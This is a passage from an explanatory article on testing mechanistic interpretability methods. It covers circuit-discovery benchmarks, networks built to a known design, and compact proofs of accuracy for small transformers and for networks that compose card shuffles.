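The more careful estimates did best overall. Patching each connection had the best score on GPT-2 small (right-hand column), but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest its results were uneven because it is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which can miss the effect of removing several together. The comparison is limited, since only one network has a known circuit and the two columns use different measures. Still, a method can find a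 circuit that reproduces one model's behaviour well and yet be bad at finding the connections another network was built to use.

The second half of the benchmark starts from an algorithm and scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. A method that learns a rotation of the activations located the position in Llama 3.1 8B with 91% accuracy at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons.

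For the carry in two-digit sums, the rotation method reached only 65% at Llama's best layer, and every method was at chance level on Gemma-2. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later reversed this failure with a slightly more flexible map, then showed that the success meant little. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether their methods had missed the carry or the models had none. The 6502 chip does have a carry, so a method that failed to find it there would be at fault.

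*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition on this benchmark, says that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects produced better circuits. Methods that used non-linear functions were much better at locating variables, but functions that flexible can also find variables that a trained network doesn't use. Researchers could check for this by taking networks built to run a known algorithm and testing whether the method also "finds" the variables of a different algorithm.

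### From built networks to trained ones

*Tracr* recommends treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". This seems right, because a network compiled from a short program always has a short explanation. A method that always produces short explanations could do well on such networks but give a false one for a trained network that relies on thousands of rules of thumb.

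The networks in *InterpBench* have a different weakness. The evidence that they run the chosen algorithms is that they respond correctly to interchange interventions, a kind of test that researchers want to validate. This problem is limited because the designers decided in advance which head or perceptron would hold each variable, so nobody could search for a convoluted map afterwards.

Failure on a purpose-built network is more informative than success. If a method can't find a circuit in a small network designed to contain it, researchers have little reason to trust the circuits it finds in large ones. Success may depend on some peculiarity of how researchers built the network, as it may with the planted behaviours in auditing games.

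### Proving that a network finds the largest number

A proof can test an explanation of a trained network even if nobody knows the true mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no multilayer perceptrons, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers answered correctly on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

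The researchers found a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 39, 40 and 12, the head puts roughly 77% of its attention on the 40 and nearly all the rest on the 39, and the network outputs 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this hardly matters because all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 8,000.

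Each proof shows that a particular network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. It consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the network's weights and an argument that, for any network of the same design, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation the program does.

The simplest program runs the network on every input. It needs no explanation and gives the exact accuracy, but takes an enormous amount of calculation. A program that always returns zero takes almost no calculation, but zero is a useless lower bound because it is true of every network. A good explanation should allow a short calculation that gives a bound close to the real accuracy.

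| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat all fairly small numbers alike, with a refined bound | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. For example, the network must be right on the input 5, 31, 40 and 12 if it is right whenever the numbers before the final 12 are a mixture of 40s and 5s, or of 40s and 31s. The program can therefore skip inputs with four different numbers.

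The shorter proofs use more of what the network has learned. Since the head gives little attention to any number well below the largest, the program assumes that all such numbers affect the output as badly as the worst of them could, instead of checking each one. This saves time but lowers the bound, because the worst cases for different parts of the calculation may not be able to occur together.

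Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms that both depend on the last number. If that number is even, the terms are 10 and 0, and if it is odd, they are 0 and 10, so the margin is always 10. But a program that takes the minimum of each term separately gets a lower bound of 0, which is too low to prove that the network answers correctly. The refinement in the table reduces this loss by moving the part of one term that varies most with a number they share into the other term, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

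In this kind of test, someone who misunderstands the network may get a poor bound but never a false one. A complete printout of a model's multiplications also does badly, because to cover every input it would have to be as long as the proof that checks each one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

There is also some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Several of the shorter proofs assume that a number's size alone determines how much attention it gets. Among the 151 networks, those where this assumption was closer to the truth tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, how closely the assumption held accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

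However, the table makes the explanation look somewhat more useful than it was. By far the largest reduction in computation comes between the first proof and the second, and the second proof relies mainly on the network's design and only a little on what the network learned. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy also leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unproven, although the network gets almost all of them right.

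### Why small errors accumulate

An explanation leaves small deviations in the weights unexplained, but these usually have little effect on the output because they tend to cancel. Suppose a network's score includes 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, their total will typically be about 10 in size, so a right answer that leads by 30 almost certainly stays ahead. But a proof has to cover the case where all 100 errors count against the right answer, and their total of 100 is more than the lead.

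Ablation replaces the unexplained parts with average or random values, whereas a proof in effect gives them the most harmful values possible. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three matrices that the network multiplies together to determine where it attends. Each simplification was nearly exact, and so was the simplified version of the product. But when they allowed for the worst way the three small errors could combine, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the proven bound worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid this, but a short proof is supposed to save that work.

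They suspect that errors in a network often fail to build up for no short reason. If so, even a perfect explanation of everything orderly in a large model might not lead to a useful proof, because the noise would remain. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would give up certainty.

Other researchers have since used the approach to evaluate explanations of modular addition, the task of the clock and pizza networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds there, and applies the idea to crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share their features across layers. According to the paper, the main obstacle for larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people had so far done by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks to automate the discovery of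 circuits with provable guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the narrower aim of extending a finding about one input to a limited neighbourhood of similar inputs.

### The dispute over shuffled cards

Proofs have also helped with a disagreement about a mechanism. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and these shuffles form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

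Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such a network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and finds the shuffle that corresponds to the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded instead that each neuron is linked to a set of shuffles, such as all those that move the second card to fourth place. The neuron is inactive if the combined shuffle belongs to its set, so when it is active, it counts against every shuffle in the set. The network eliminates sets in this way until one shuffle is left.

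In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) thought both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. The first account left open how the network multiplies matrices with neurons that can only add their inputs and cut off negative values. The second fit many different sets of weights, including some that would not work, and omitted the constant that the network adds to each answer's score.

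Their own account is easiest to picture with four cards. Each shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners in the same way. With five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The matrices in the first account move this figure, and the sets in the second account are the shuffles that take one particular corner to another. If $x$ and $y$ are the two shuffles and $z$ is a possible answer, part of the network gives $z$ the score

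$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ each run over the corners, $\rho$ turns a shuffle into the matrix that moves the corners, $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$, and $a$ is a fixed direction. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. If $z$ is the right answer, undoing $x$ and $y$ leaves no shuffle, so the matrix moves no corners. The product of $b$ and $b'$ is then largest when they are the same corner. Those terms would reduce the score most, but the last factor makes them zero. If $z$ is wrong, the matrix moves some corners, so pairs with large products can have a nonzero last factor, and the score drops.

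This account also explains a puzzling result from the first study, that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to this account, the common kind needs only five corners and so at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners, while the rare kind needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

### What each account could guarantee

Wu and colleagues then asked what the explanations could prove about 100 networks trained on five cards. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score leads in that network. It then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 8 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 5, the real network must also be right.

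In the idealised network for the new account, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so a single run finds it. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, while the account based on sets of shuffles gave no guarantee for any of them. Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier accounts alone.

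The new account also failed on many networks, and its average guarantee was only 50.4%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks worked differently. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of corners were missing. For the 55 networks without these differences, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier studies had noticed, so checking for those properties could not have shown that about half the networks worked in some further way that nobody understood.

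Interventions had not exposed the gap either. Stander and colleagues had tested their account by changing parts of a network. For example, reversing the sign of one input's representation destroyed the network's accuracy, while reversing both did no harm. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers on a 53-hour clock and got similar results. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no suitable sets to use, so the account could not be true of them. The original tests were therefore weak evidence, because a network with a different mechanism would also have passed them. More specific interventions might have distinguished the accounts.

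A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for the set-based explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A successful proof is much stronger evidence in favour, but it does not rule out other explanations that would do as well, and even tiny networks can have many explanations that pass the same test.

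This test combines parts of the mechanists' and predictivists' standards. The explanation has to describe the parts of the network, as mechanists want, and the guarantee weakens if the real weights are far from the ones the explanation implies. But the explanation is scored only on what it guarantees about outputs, which is what predictivists care about. Mechanists may find this too harsh on Stander and colleagues, whose observations about single neurons were true but scored zero. Predictivists may ask why anyone needs an explanation to save a second and a half when a computer can simply check all 14,400 pairs. The saving would matter for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to check, but a proof for such a model would also have to account for far more unexplained noise.
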